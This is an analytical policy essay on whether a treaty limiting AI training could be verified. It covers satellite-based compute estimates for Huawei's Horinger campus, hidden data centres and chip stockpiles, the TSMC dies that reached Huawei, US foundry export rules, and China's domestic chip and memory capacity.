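The United States and China matter most because they hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. The other 18% would be about 3.6 million H100e if that share held for the stock at the end of 2025, which is far too many to ignore. American companies own some of those chips, and the US government could require them to report and restrict their foreign data centres even if the host country did not take part. If a local company had bought its chips outright, the US government could only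 block further sales to it.

China's government made some of the country's largest technology companies wait months for H200 chips they badly wanted, and decided how many could enter the country and where they should go. This is encouraging because enforcing a training limit would take the same kind of control. But the government used that control to make China less dependent on American chips, and the more it succeeds, the less the United States could gain by offering chips in exchange for compliance.

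## Finding data centres that a state has not declared

A state that had declared all its AI chips would still have to prove it to its rivals, because its register would look the same as one that left out 20,000 chips. Barnett calls this the problem of mutual verification, and it applies to the United States as much as to China.

The United States might have the harder job, because it has far more chips. If the United States and China held 72% and 10% of the world's 20 million H100e, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, a register that missed 1% of each country's chips would miss about 140,000 H100e in the United States and 20,000 in China. The missing American chips could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 15 weeks, while the Chinese ones would need two years.

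### Measuring Horinger from satellite images

Outsiders can estimate the computing power of a Chinese data centre without entering it. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) does this for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, using commercial satellite images and public documents.

Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so a building's cooling capacity shows roughly how much power its computers can use. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone had few cooling towers, which suggested that they held ordinary servers, so Cottier and Bye left them out. Four finished buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment.

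The images also showed which buildings were running. Spinning fans caused coloured ghosting in some images, and another showed what looked like vapour above a cooling tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the site, also notes that cars had appeared outside one building. By August 2026 three of the four buildings were operating. The fourth had completed an acceptance filing in September, according to a local government notice, and Epoch AI expected it to start operating in December.

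Images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei fills each building with chips it sold about four months earlier. Epoch AI also assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. These assumptions lead to an estimate of about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together they equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

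Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 1.1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger has about 7% of that. The ends of the interval give 3% and 13%, so it is likely but not certain that Horinger has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, as Cottier and Bye write.

The power estimate seems fairly reliable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, although Epoch AI tuned its model partly on the same sites it used to check it. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared its figure for Horinger with a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Misreading the equipment can still produce a very large error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and calculated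 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for the site's size.

The assumption about chips is more worrying for an inspector. Horinger uses about 18% as much power as Colossus 2 but has only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. The same three buildings would hold about 200,000 H100e if Huawei had filled them with smuggled Nvidia chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, and they would probably look the same from above.

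Official Chinese figures don't settle the matter. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los centros de datos* (2026) gives the authorities' total for the Horinger zone, which has 62 data-centre projects at various stages, as about 150,000 petaflops. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 160,000 8-bit petaflops. The official figure comes without a number format. If it also counts 8-bit operations, the two figures contradict each other, but if it counts 16-bit operations, Huawei would have roughly half the zone's capacity, which is plausible. States exchanging registers would have to agree on details like the number format, or they would mistake differences in units for cheating.

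### Smaller, buried and shared sites

Huawei announced the Horinger project, and officials held a ceremony when builders began clearing the land in October 2023. The study therefore shows how well outsiders can measure a site they already know about, which is easier than finding a hidden one.

Epoch AI usually hears of a site from news reports, company statements or social media before it looks at any images. For example, The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi. Researchers then searched one county there, found a large area of newly cleared land and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A government hiding a data centre would try to keep it out of the news, so its rivals might have to search a whole country.

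Epoch AI says that it may miss many data centres below 100 MW, and a site just under that size could train a frontier model of 2025. At Horinger's efficiency, a 100 MW site would hold about 48,000 H100e and could repeat the Grok 4 training run in ten months. At Colossus 2's efficiency, it would hold about 118,000 and could do so in four. A cluster of a thousand H100e, enough to break the draft agreement's limit in a month, would need only one or two megawatts.

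Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large sites are easy to discover because their chillers are hard to hide. Even a buried 100 MW site would have to release its heat through cooling towers on the surface or big pipes to a river or the sea, and analysts might also notice the digging. But a 2 MW site could probably release its heat through a few units on the roof of an ordinary factory.

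Even some large data centres lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but a state that cared more about secrecy than cost might still use it.

A data centre's electricity supply can also help reveal it, though a site can generate its own power. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes Galaxy, a campus in Inner Mongolia with its own wind farms and batteries and no central chiller plant. Such a site would leave less trace in a grid company's accounts, but 420 MW of wind turbines are hard to hide. Horinger took 20 months from the clearing of the land to the first running building, but the builders finished Galaxy's first 120 MW in less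 than a year, so rivals cannot count on 20 months of warning.

The best place to hide a cluster may be inside a known data centre. Reporters covering Galaxy describe a single 5 MW hall that would use less than 1% of the power planned for the campus. It could hold roughly 2,400 to 5,900 H100e and break the draft's limit in five to twelve days. An estimate that may be off by a factor of 1.4 is too imprecise to show whether a hall that size is missing from the register, so inspectors would have to search the buildings.

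### How complete the public lists are

Public researchers have mapped much more of the world's AI computing power than they used to. An earlier dataset of AI supercomputers covered an estimated 10–20% of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so the list might be missing anywhere from about a fifth to more than two-thirds of the total.

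A data centre can be missing from Epoch AI's list without being secret, because the list consists mostly of American sites and, with some exceptions, covers only those that opened in 2024 or later. Cottier and Bye also searched the main Chinese hubs and found just two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is some evidence that those hubs have no large group of bigger sites, but it is weak evidence about sites elsewhere.

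Intelligence agencies presumably know more, since they have better satellites and can intercept communications, but outsiders can't easily judge how much more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate.

### Records and people

Sales records could reveal a large hidden stockpile of Huawei's chips but, as with smuggled chips, would not reveal one of only a few thousand. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger accounts for about 11% of these, which leaves roughly 800,000 elsewhere. If China declared sites with room for only 600,000, American officials would know to ask where the rest were.

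The people involved may be the best source of information about small clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also presents images as one tool among several. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification. Three involve chips or devices attached to chips, and the other three are whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence.

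A whistleblower programme would give staff a safe and private way to report an undeclared site, and a reason to do so. If each person who knew about a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be about 39% with 50 people and 87% with 200. The real chances would be lower if the state picked loyal people, watched them and threatened their families. But most engineers with the skills a secret project needs have worked in companies or universities, and have colleagues who would notice if they disappeared.

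Inspectors could also interview staff at declared sites, suppliers and power companies, and look for contradictions between their accounts. Better lie detection might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies can start looking for undeclared data centres without the other state's permission, and they already watch technology companies in rival countries. But an agency often cannot share its evidence without exposing its source, so the United States might know that a hidden site existed and be unable to convince its allies.

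Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as "unclear", so any figure for how long a site could stay hidden is largely a guess. At the illustrative 5% monthly chance of detection used earlier, half of all secret projects would stay hidden for more than 13 months. If a state needed 20 months to build a site like Horinger's first building, it would have a 64% chance of being caught before it switched on any chips. A state that moved chips into an existing building would avoid nearly all of that risk.

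Hidden sites also limit the value of good monitoring elsewhere. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so a regime's chance of catching violations is roughly its chance of catching the best-hidden kind. If inspectors would detect 95% of forbidden training runs in declared data centres but only 30% of those in secret ones, a cheat would build a secret one, and the regime would be about 30% effective. Their proposals are for detecting uses of thousands of chips over several months, which are considerably easier to detect than breaches of the draft agreement's limit of 16 chips.

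### Military chips and stockpiles

States keep some sites secret for reasons unrelated to AI limits. Barnett notes that states may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and may refuse to include them in tracking. He sees the same difficulty with classified research. A state with no secret AI programme might still turn inspectors away, and its rivals could not tell that it had none.

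States may be able to declare such sites without opening them. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of who owns which chips is less sensitive than information about what the chips do. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though each could have used the information to choose targets.

Declarations still need checking. A full exemption for military sites would undermine those checks, because a state with even a few thousand uninspected chips could break the training limit without hiding anything. Armed forces could move their large AI clusters to separate buildings that inspectors may enter, and keep only small ones at secret sites. Rivals could then watch the secret sites from outside for signs of heavy cooling or new power lines. This monitoring would give reasonable protection against a cluster of 50,000 chips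 but very little against one of 1,000.

Stockpiled chips would be even harder to find. A state that expects a ban could buy chips while this is legal and store them, or a company could do so on its behalf. Chips in storage use no power and give off no heat, so the methods that worked at Horinger would not detect them. Only purchase records or an informant would reveal them. A state could also move some of its chips during the 120 days the draft allows for declaring them, and negotiations would give it much longer notice. Records that companies made before anyone expected a ban would therefore be more useful than later ones.

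An owner has to plug the chips in to train anything, which makes them easier to detect. But if the building, power and cooling already exist, a training run on a thousand chips would finish about a month later.

### What missile inspectors could see

The usual precedent for rivals inspecting each other is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads by the treaty's counting rules. The two governments exchanged lists of what they had and where it was, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and let inspectors visit declared bases at short notice. Inspectors also permanently monitored the gates of certain factories that assembled mobile missiles.

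When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host could cover them to conceal their design. The treaty also did not require either side to account for warheads in storage. The negotiators limited missiles and bombers largely because these were big enough to count.

A treaty could limit large data centres with about as much confidence as START limited missile silos, and Horinger suggests that satellites would provide much of the verification. Enforcing a limit on training requires more than monitoring large data centres, because a state can break it with only as many chips as fit in a few lorries.

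START could also tolerate small errors, because twenty hidden warheads would have changed little between two countries with thousands each. A thousand hidden chips would be 0.005% of a stock of 20 million. The same share of START's 6,000 warheads is about a third of one warhead.

Only armed forces buy missiles, but a chip that runs a shop's website assistant can also train a forbidden model. Inspectors would therefore have to examine thousands of commercial buildings, whose owners have trade secrets to protect.

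Hidden chips are in one respect easier to detect than hidden missiles, which can still be a threat after years in a shed. The chips have to run for weeks or months, with staff around them, to produce a dangerous model, and someone may notice during that time.

### Whether a fair chance of detection would deter

Supporters of a regime can reply that inspectors need not find every hidden site, as long as the risk of discovery puts governments off building one. Suppose that a government would gain G from a successful secret run and lose L if rivals discovered it in time. With a probability p of discovery, cheating is a bad bet when:

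p × L > (1 − p) × G

At the same 5% chance of discovery a month, a run of four and a half months has a 21% chance of being discovered, and a two-year run has a 71% chance. The loss from being discovered would therefore have to be nearly four times the gain to deter the shorter run, but only about two-fifths of the gain to deter the longer one. A government that first had to spend 20 months building a site would also face about a 71% chance of discovery, even if it then did the shorter run. Deterrence therefore works much better against a state that has to start from nothing than against one with stored chips and a building ready.

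Whether penalties deter cheating also depends on how much governments want what they would give up. If leaders believed that a secret model would give them lasting military superiority, hardly any penalty would deter them. If they had joined the agreement because they thought such a model might kill everyone, including them, they would have much less to gain by cheating. Each government would presumably contain people of both opinions, and its rivals could not be sure which of them would be in charge in five years.

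It is also unclear whether anyone would impose the penalty. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, cyberattacks and military strikes. They observe that these would hurt both sides, and hope that the threat of them would be enough. But a threat is easy to doubt when carrying it out would hurt whoever made it, especially if the evidence is one blurred image and a source who cannot be named. Barnett counts weak deterrence and enforcement as a separate way of losing the option to restrain AI, though he considers it reversible.

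The record on export controls is not encouraging. The Commerce Department took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed, one company in a friendly country, even though the penalty had few downsides for the United States. It would be a far bigger step for either the United States or China to accuse the other of breaking a treaty.

For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps. A state could ask for an explanation, then investigate a particular site, demand closer checks, insist that certain clusters pause and finally impose partial penalties. They also mention the practice in nuclear non-proliferation of presuming that a state which refuses to cooperate has something serious to hide. Under that presumption, the accuser would only have to prove that inspectors had been kept out. The steps would have to be quick, however. If each one took two weeks, a cheat with a thousand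 chips could finish its run before the first investigation produced results.

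## Counting new chips: the Huawei dies made in Taiwan

A state that hides a data centre also has to fill it with chips. If inspectors knew how many AI chips the world's factories had made and where each one had gone, they could spot a shortfall in the records before searching any buildings. Barnett thinks tracking new production is "considerably easier" than tracking chips already sold, because so few factories make AI chips. But one of the biggest known leaks started at the most important of them, TSMC. It made dies for one customer that ended up in AI chips sold by Huawei, which TSMC was barred from supplying.

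### From design to server

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, with expected sales of more than 6 million in 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon deployed about 2 million Trainium2 chips that year and that Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend chips. The chips differ a lot in computing power, so these totals are only a rough guide to market share.

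A foundry uses lithography machines to print the design many times on a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. It then tests the dies on each wafer, and the share that work is the yield. Memory makers produce HBM by stacking thin memory chips. A packaging plant joins one or more working dies to several stacks of HBM, and a server maker installs the finished chips.

| Step | Leading firms | What a monitor could count |
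|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Nothing physical |
| Lithography tools | ASML | Machines delivered |
| Foundry | TSMC | Wafers, and dies that pass testing |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell | Servers, and the chips in them by serial number |

The best places to count chips are in the middle of the supply chain. Counting lithography machines reveals a factory's capacity but not its output, and chips already in servers are on their way to many buyers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of the wafers, packaging and HBM that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use. For the wafers and packaging, Epoch AI has to follow only one supplier, TSMC.

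### Two counts that should match

Counting at two steps is much more useful than counting at one, because a cheat then has to falsify both. Suppose that a foundry processes 10,000 wafers, that each has room for 60 dies, and that 70% of the dies work:

10,000 wafers × 60 dies × 0.70 = 420,000 working dies

Suppose also that each finished chip needs one die and six stacks of HBM, and that memory makers have delivered 2.52 million stacks:

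2,520,000 stacks ÷ 6 = 420,000 chips

Both counts suggest 420,000 chips. If the packaging plant declares only 370,000, then 50,000 dies and 300,000 stacks are missing. If only dies were missing, the yield might have been worse than the foundry thought. But the dies and stacks are missing in exactly the proportion a chip needs, so somebody has probably packaged them elsewhere.

The method is much better at finding large gaps than small ones. If the true yield were 65%, the foundry would have made 390,000 working dies, so an error of five percentage points in the estimated yield could hide 30,000 chips. To notice a gap of only a thousand chips, inspectors would have to know the yield to within about 0.17 points. Recording every die that passes its test and tracking it individually would work better, and the draft's monitors could do this if they were in the factory.

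Timing also causes errors, because dies may wait months for memory and finished chips may wait for servers. Epoch AI therefore assigns components to the quarter in which manufacturers used them, rather than the quarter in which the finished chip was sold.

### How the orders got through

US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that chips TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says the exports took place in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

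BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains how a customer could get such an order past a foundry. The export rules restricted chips above a certain performance level, but the foundry largely had to rely on what the designer said about a chip's performance. In 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. It later found that chips with fewer transistors, which this warning didn't cover, could also exceed the performance limit.

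A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and hire another company to package it into something more powerful. Even when the foundry did the packaging itself, its contract might not allow it to examine the design file, and BIS says performance can be hard to judge from the file anyway.

TSMC knew how many wafers it had processed and where it had sent them, but not whose chips were on them.

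The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a Huawei AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. Nobody had discovered it by counting chips. The Commerce Department investigated, and TSMC reportedly told its Chinese customers that from 11 November it would stop making AI processors for them at 7 nanometres and below, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI processors*. (The nanometre figure, or "node", labels a generation of chipmaking technology, and smaller numbers are more advanced.) Huawei already had the dies by the time this cutoff began.

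In January 2025 the department blacklisted 16 companies in China and Singapore, including Sophgo. BIS does not appear to have announced any penalty against TSMC. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, as it did in February 2026 when Applied Materials settled a case over chipmaking equipment sent to SMIC, China's leading foundry. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* puts that fine at about $252 million. The prospect of fines on this scale gives a foundry good reason to ask its customers more questions, but the fines come too late to recover any dies.

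### How many dies Huawei received

TSMC must know the true number but has not published it. The best-known estimate, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, is more than 2.9 million dies (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). Huawei can use these dies in either of its main AI chips, the 910B, which contains one, or the newer 910C, which contains two.

If Huawei turned all of the dies made in Taiwan into 910Cs without losing any, it would have about 1.45 million chips. You et al. estimate that 600,000 910Cs equal about 460,000 H100e, so the whole stock would come to about 1.1 million H100e. That is well above the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for smuggled chips. The stock would be enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two weeks.

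Later evidence is consistent with a number in the millions but does not give a more precise figure. In August 2026 Moolenaar wrote that Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies. This may not be independent evidence, since he could have drawn on the estimate SemiAnalysis had published almost a year earlier.

A better test is to compare the dies with the chips that Huawei has shipped. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, about 50,000 of them 910Cs, and projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs for 2025. They also estimate that China had bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, at four stacks for each 910B and eight for each 910C. The accounts then look like this:

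| | Dies (millions) | HBM stacks (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign stock | 2.9 | 13.0 |
| Used in chips shipped in 2024 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Used in chips shipped in 2025 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Left over | 0.9 | 4.9 |

The leftover dies could make about 440,000 more 910Cs, or roughly 340,000 H100e, and there would be more than enough memory for them. The table also assumes that Huawei used only TSMC's dies. SMIC was making Ascend dies as well, so Huawei could have more TSMC dies in stock than the table shows.

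But the leftovers may not be a secret reserve. Packaging ruins some dies and some memory, other Chinese designers use HBM too, and some chips were presumably finished but not yet shipped. The original estimate of 2.9 million could also be too high. An American inspector who saw a gap this large would have specific questions for Huawei, but could not yet accuse it of wrongdoing.

Other analysts' figures leave a different gap. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated 450,000 910Bs in 2024 and 350,000 of each chip in 2025. Those contain about 1.5 million dies, half a million fewer than SemiAnalysis's figures imply. The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was much lower, at 200,000 Ascend chips in total. You and colleagues think the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which seems the most likely explanation. If so, most of Huawei's chips that year depended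 on foreign dies, foreign memory or both.

### Memory bought before the deadline

China acquired most of its foreign HBM without deception. On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on selling advanced HBM to China but didn't require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in that month, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Seven million stacks are enough for 875,000 910Cs. Buyers also had months of warning before the announcement, because officials and the press had discussed the controls openly.

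These sales were legal when Samsung made them, so knowing the customers would not have prevented them. A state that expected limits on AI development could stockpile memory and dies as well as finished chips. Inspectors could still ask for the sales records afterwards. Samsung's records would show how many memory stacks it had shipped, and China would then have to explain where they were.

Some HBM reached China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues say that two companies supplied it inside chips that did not work, a practice they think has now stopped. If a packaging plant attaches real memory to worthless dies, the number of memory stacks matches the number of finished chips, so nothing seems to be missing. Inspectors would have to test a sample of the chips as well as count them.

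Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, and its own memory industry to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They now seem to have underestimated Huawei's supplies. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that 907,000 910Cs had been sold by the end of March 2026, about 200,000 more than SemiAnalysis's total for the end of 2025. Making those extra chips would take 1.6 million stacks in three months. The difference is rough, because the two totals may rest on different methods, but it suggests that China had more foreign memory left than SemiAnalysis thought, had smuggled in more, or was making its own faster than expected.

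### What foundries must now check

In January 2025 BIS stopped relying on designers' descriptions of their chips. Under its foundry due-diligence rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made at about 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip that needs an export licence. The rule originally provided three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised attests that the chip is below the performance limit, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains.
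2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm WSGR, it must then attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors or, subject to further conditions, that it has no HBM.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list makes a similar attestation.

BIS preferred these tests because companies in the supply chain can check them. A foundry knows which node it is using, and it can confirm the number of transistors with the company that packages the chip.

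BIS approves designers individually, after reviewing their applications. Authorised designers meet a lower standard. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in China, and give the foundry information about their customers, which the foundry passes to BIS. Foundries also report to BIS every quarter on the restricted chips they make for these designers, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*. Authorisation is meant to be temporary. After 31 December 2026, a designer that has applied for approval keeps its authorisation for only 180 days. The deadline was originally in April, but BIS (2026) postponed it.

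For a while it was unclear how much of the foundry rule still applied, because it relied on a worldwide licence requirement, and the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had cast doubt on that requirement. In his August 2026 letter, Moolenaar complained that foundries might now be able to send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. But he also wrote that foundries had generally kept complying.

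The rule BIS issued in November 2026 mostly settles the matter. Foundries now need a licence to ship these chips to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. According to National Law Review, the second and third ways around the presumption are also no longer available for designers in China or with a parent company there. The same applies to designers in several other groups of countries, including the five that BIS considers likely transit points for smuggling.

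TSMC could previously measure some Chinese designs itself and decide whether they were weak enough to make. It can no longer do so, and no mainland Chinese company is on BIS's list of approved designers. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* reports that within a day or so of the rule taking effect, TSMC had given instructions to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a licence. It now also looks more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States.

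These rules burden companies that have nothing to do with AI. The presumption covers chips for phones, televisions and cars, and TSMC held up shipments to some designers outside China while it checked them, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so any that BIS has not approved face immediate disruption.

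A front company could still get through if it set itself up in Taiwan or an allied country, hid who owned it and submitted false information about its customers. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to get networking chips made at TSMC, and that it had also had a data-centre processor made there at the 5-nanometre node. No court or agency has found this. If they are right, TSMC was still failing to recognise Huawei's orders after the Sophgo affair. BIS's review of every designer should make it harder to use front companies from 2027, if the agency has enough staff to investigate who owns the applicants.

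### Whether new chips are easier to track

On its face, the Huawei case counts against Barnett's argument. One customer of one company may have obtained more computing power than all of China's smugglers did in two years. When a few factories make nearly all the chips, one mistake about a customer can release a very large number of them.

The case still supports a narrower version of his claim, that new chips are easier to count than smuggled ones. TSMC has a record of every wafer it processed for Sophgo, and nobody has a record like that for smuggled chips. But finding out who will end up with the new chips depends on how well TSMC and BIS investigate the companies that place the orders.

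## China's own chip industry and the loss of a concentrated supply

Huawei is moving production to Chinese factories as it uses up the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. No foreign government can demand those factories' records. A second supply chain in China weakens Barnett's argument that new chips are easier to track because few factories make them. How much it weakens the argument depends on how many chips the Chinese factories can make and whether China joins a regime that limits AI development.

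### What Chinese factories can make

*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC, China's only foundry at the 7-nanometre class, used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints its finest features with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which need several passes to draw a single layer. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

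Each extra pass increases the chance of ruining a die. Industry insiders put the yield of this approach at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) put it below 50%, which gives no sign of a big improvement since the earlier estimate. All these numbers are hearsay, however, and yield depends on the size of the die. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, while TSMC would need about three, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

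SMIC aims to make 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres, five times as many as when the expansion began, and 500,000 a month by 2030. Huawei is adding two factories of its own. Tom's Hardware reports that these could eventually produce more than comparable lines at SMIC, and that outsiders are not sure who owns them.

Memory is a bigger problem. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published in November, says that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is the most likely to manage it. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT used 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and would use about 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. They think about 35% of its HBM dies work and about 70% of those survive stacking and packaging,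 for an overall yield of about 25%.

CXMT also has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. Ordinary memory currently earns more, and a wafer of it holds over three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. The prospectus for CXMT's stock-market listing in July 2026 didn't mention HBM. But state investors own more than 30% of the company, and Wang and colleagues expect the government to push it to make 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028. That would be 12% of the world's supply, up from 1% in 2025.

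Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before 2030. The lithography equipment Chinese companies sell is much less advanced. In November 2026, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment displayed a model of a new machine and said that units already in factories had processed more than 10 million wafers, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a report in the state-run Global Times. But the machine is "dry", and SMIC's AI chips need immersion machines, which shine the light through water to print finer features. ASML makes most immersion machines.

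### Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei

Epoch AI worked out how many chips Huawei could make in 2026 by adding up the memory available for each type. The last column below applies Epoch AI's conversion to each row.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
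| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. At the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, it is at most 6%.

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out during 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The reason would change, however. Epoch AI splits the gap into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing each chip does per gigabyte of it:

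2026: 73 (memory) × 2.7 (computing per gigabyte) ≈ 200

2028: 11 (memory) × 9 (computing per gigabyte) ≈ 100

Huawei's main handicap in 2026 is a shortage of memory. CXMT should have relieved much of that shortage by 2028, but Nvidia's chips will have improved so much faster that Huawei will get far less computing out of each gigabyte than Nvidia does.

The 1% figure counts only chips with Chinese HBM, which leaves out the half of Huawei's 2026 chips that use slower memory CXMT can already make in quantity. If both kinds are counted, Huawei's output using Chinese memory would be about 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's. Huawei designed the slower-memory chip, the 950PR, for the first stage of inference, when a model reads a prompt, because memory speed matters less there. It would be poor for training, but someone with nothing better could presumably train on it more slowly.

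Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek has since adapted its V4 model to run on Ascend chips, but this is inference rather than training.

The risk from untracked chips depends on their total computing power, not on how China's output compares with Nvidia's. A factory that makes 880,000 H100e a year produces a thousand about every ten hours, and a thousand are enough to break the draft agreement's ban in a month. The year's output could in principle repeat the Grok 4 training run in 17 days. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, memory makers expand their HBM capacity eighteenfold by the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12–18 million H100e that year. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia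 to make in 2028, but it equals 60–90% of all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2025.

### Why other forecasts differ

Some observers think wafers limit Huawei more than memory does. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. A rough calculation suggests how this fits with Epoch AI's view. An Ascend 950 contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for about 140 such dies, of which 56 would work at a 40% yield. Epoch AI's 1.07 million 950s would therefore need about 38,000 wafers a year, or 3,200 a month.

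SMIC's target implies that it started with about 20,000 advanced wafers a month, so the 950s would need only a sixth of them. Phones probably need far more. A recent Huawei phone processor measures 137 square millimetres, and if 70% of the processors made worked, as Epoch AI assumes for illustration, 40 million phones a year would take over 10,000 wafers a month. SMIC's lines can therefore be full while memory still limits the number of AI chips with HBM. If the Chinese government wanted AI chips more than phones, it could shift wafers from phones to AI chips, though it would soon need more memory.

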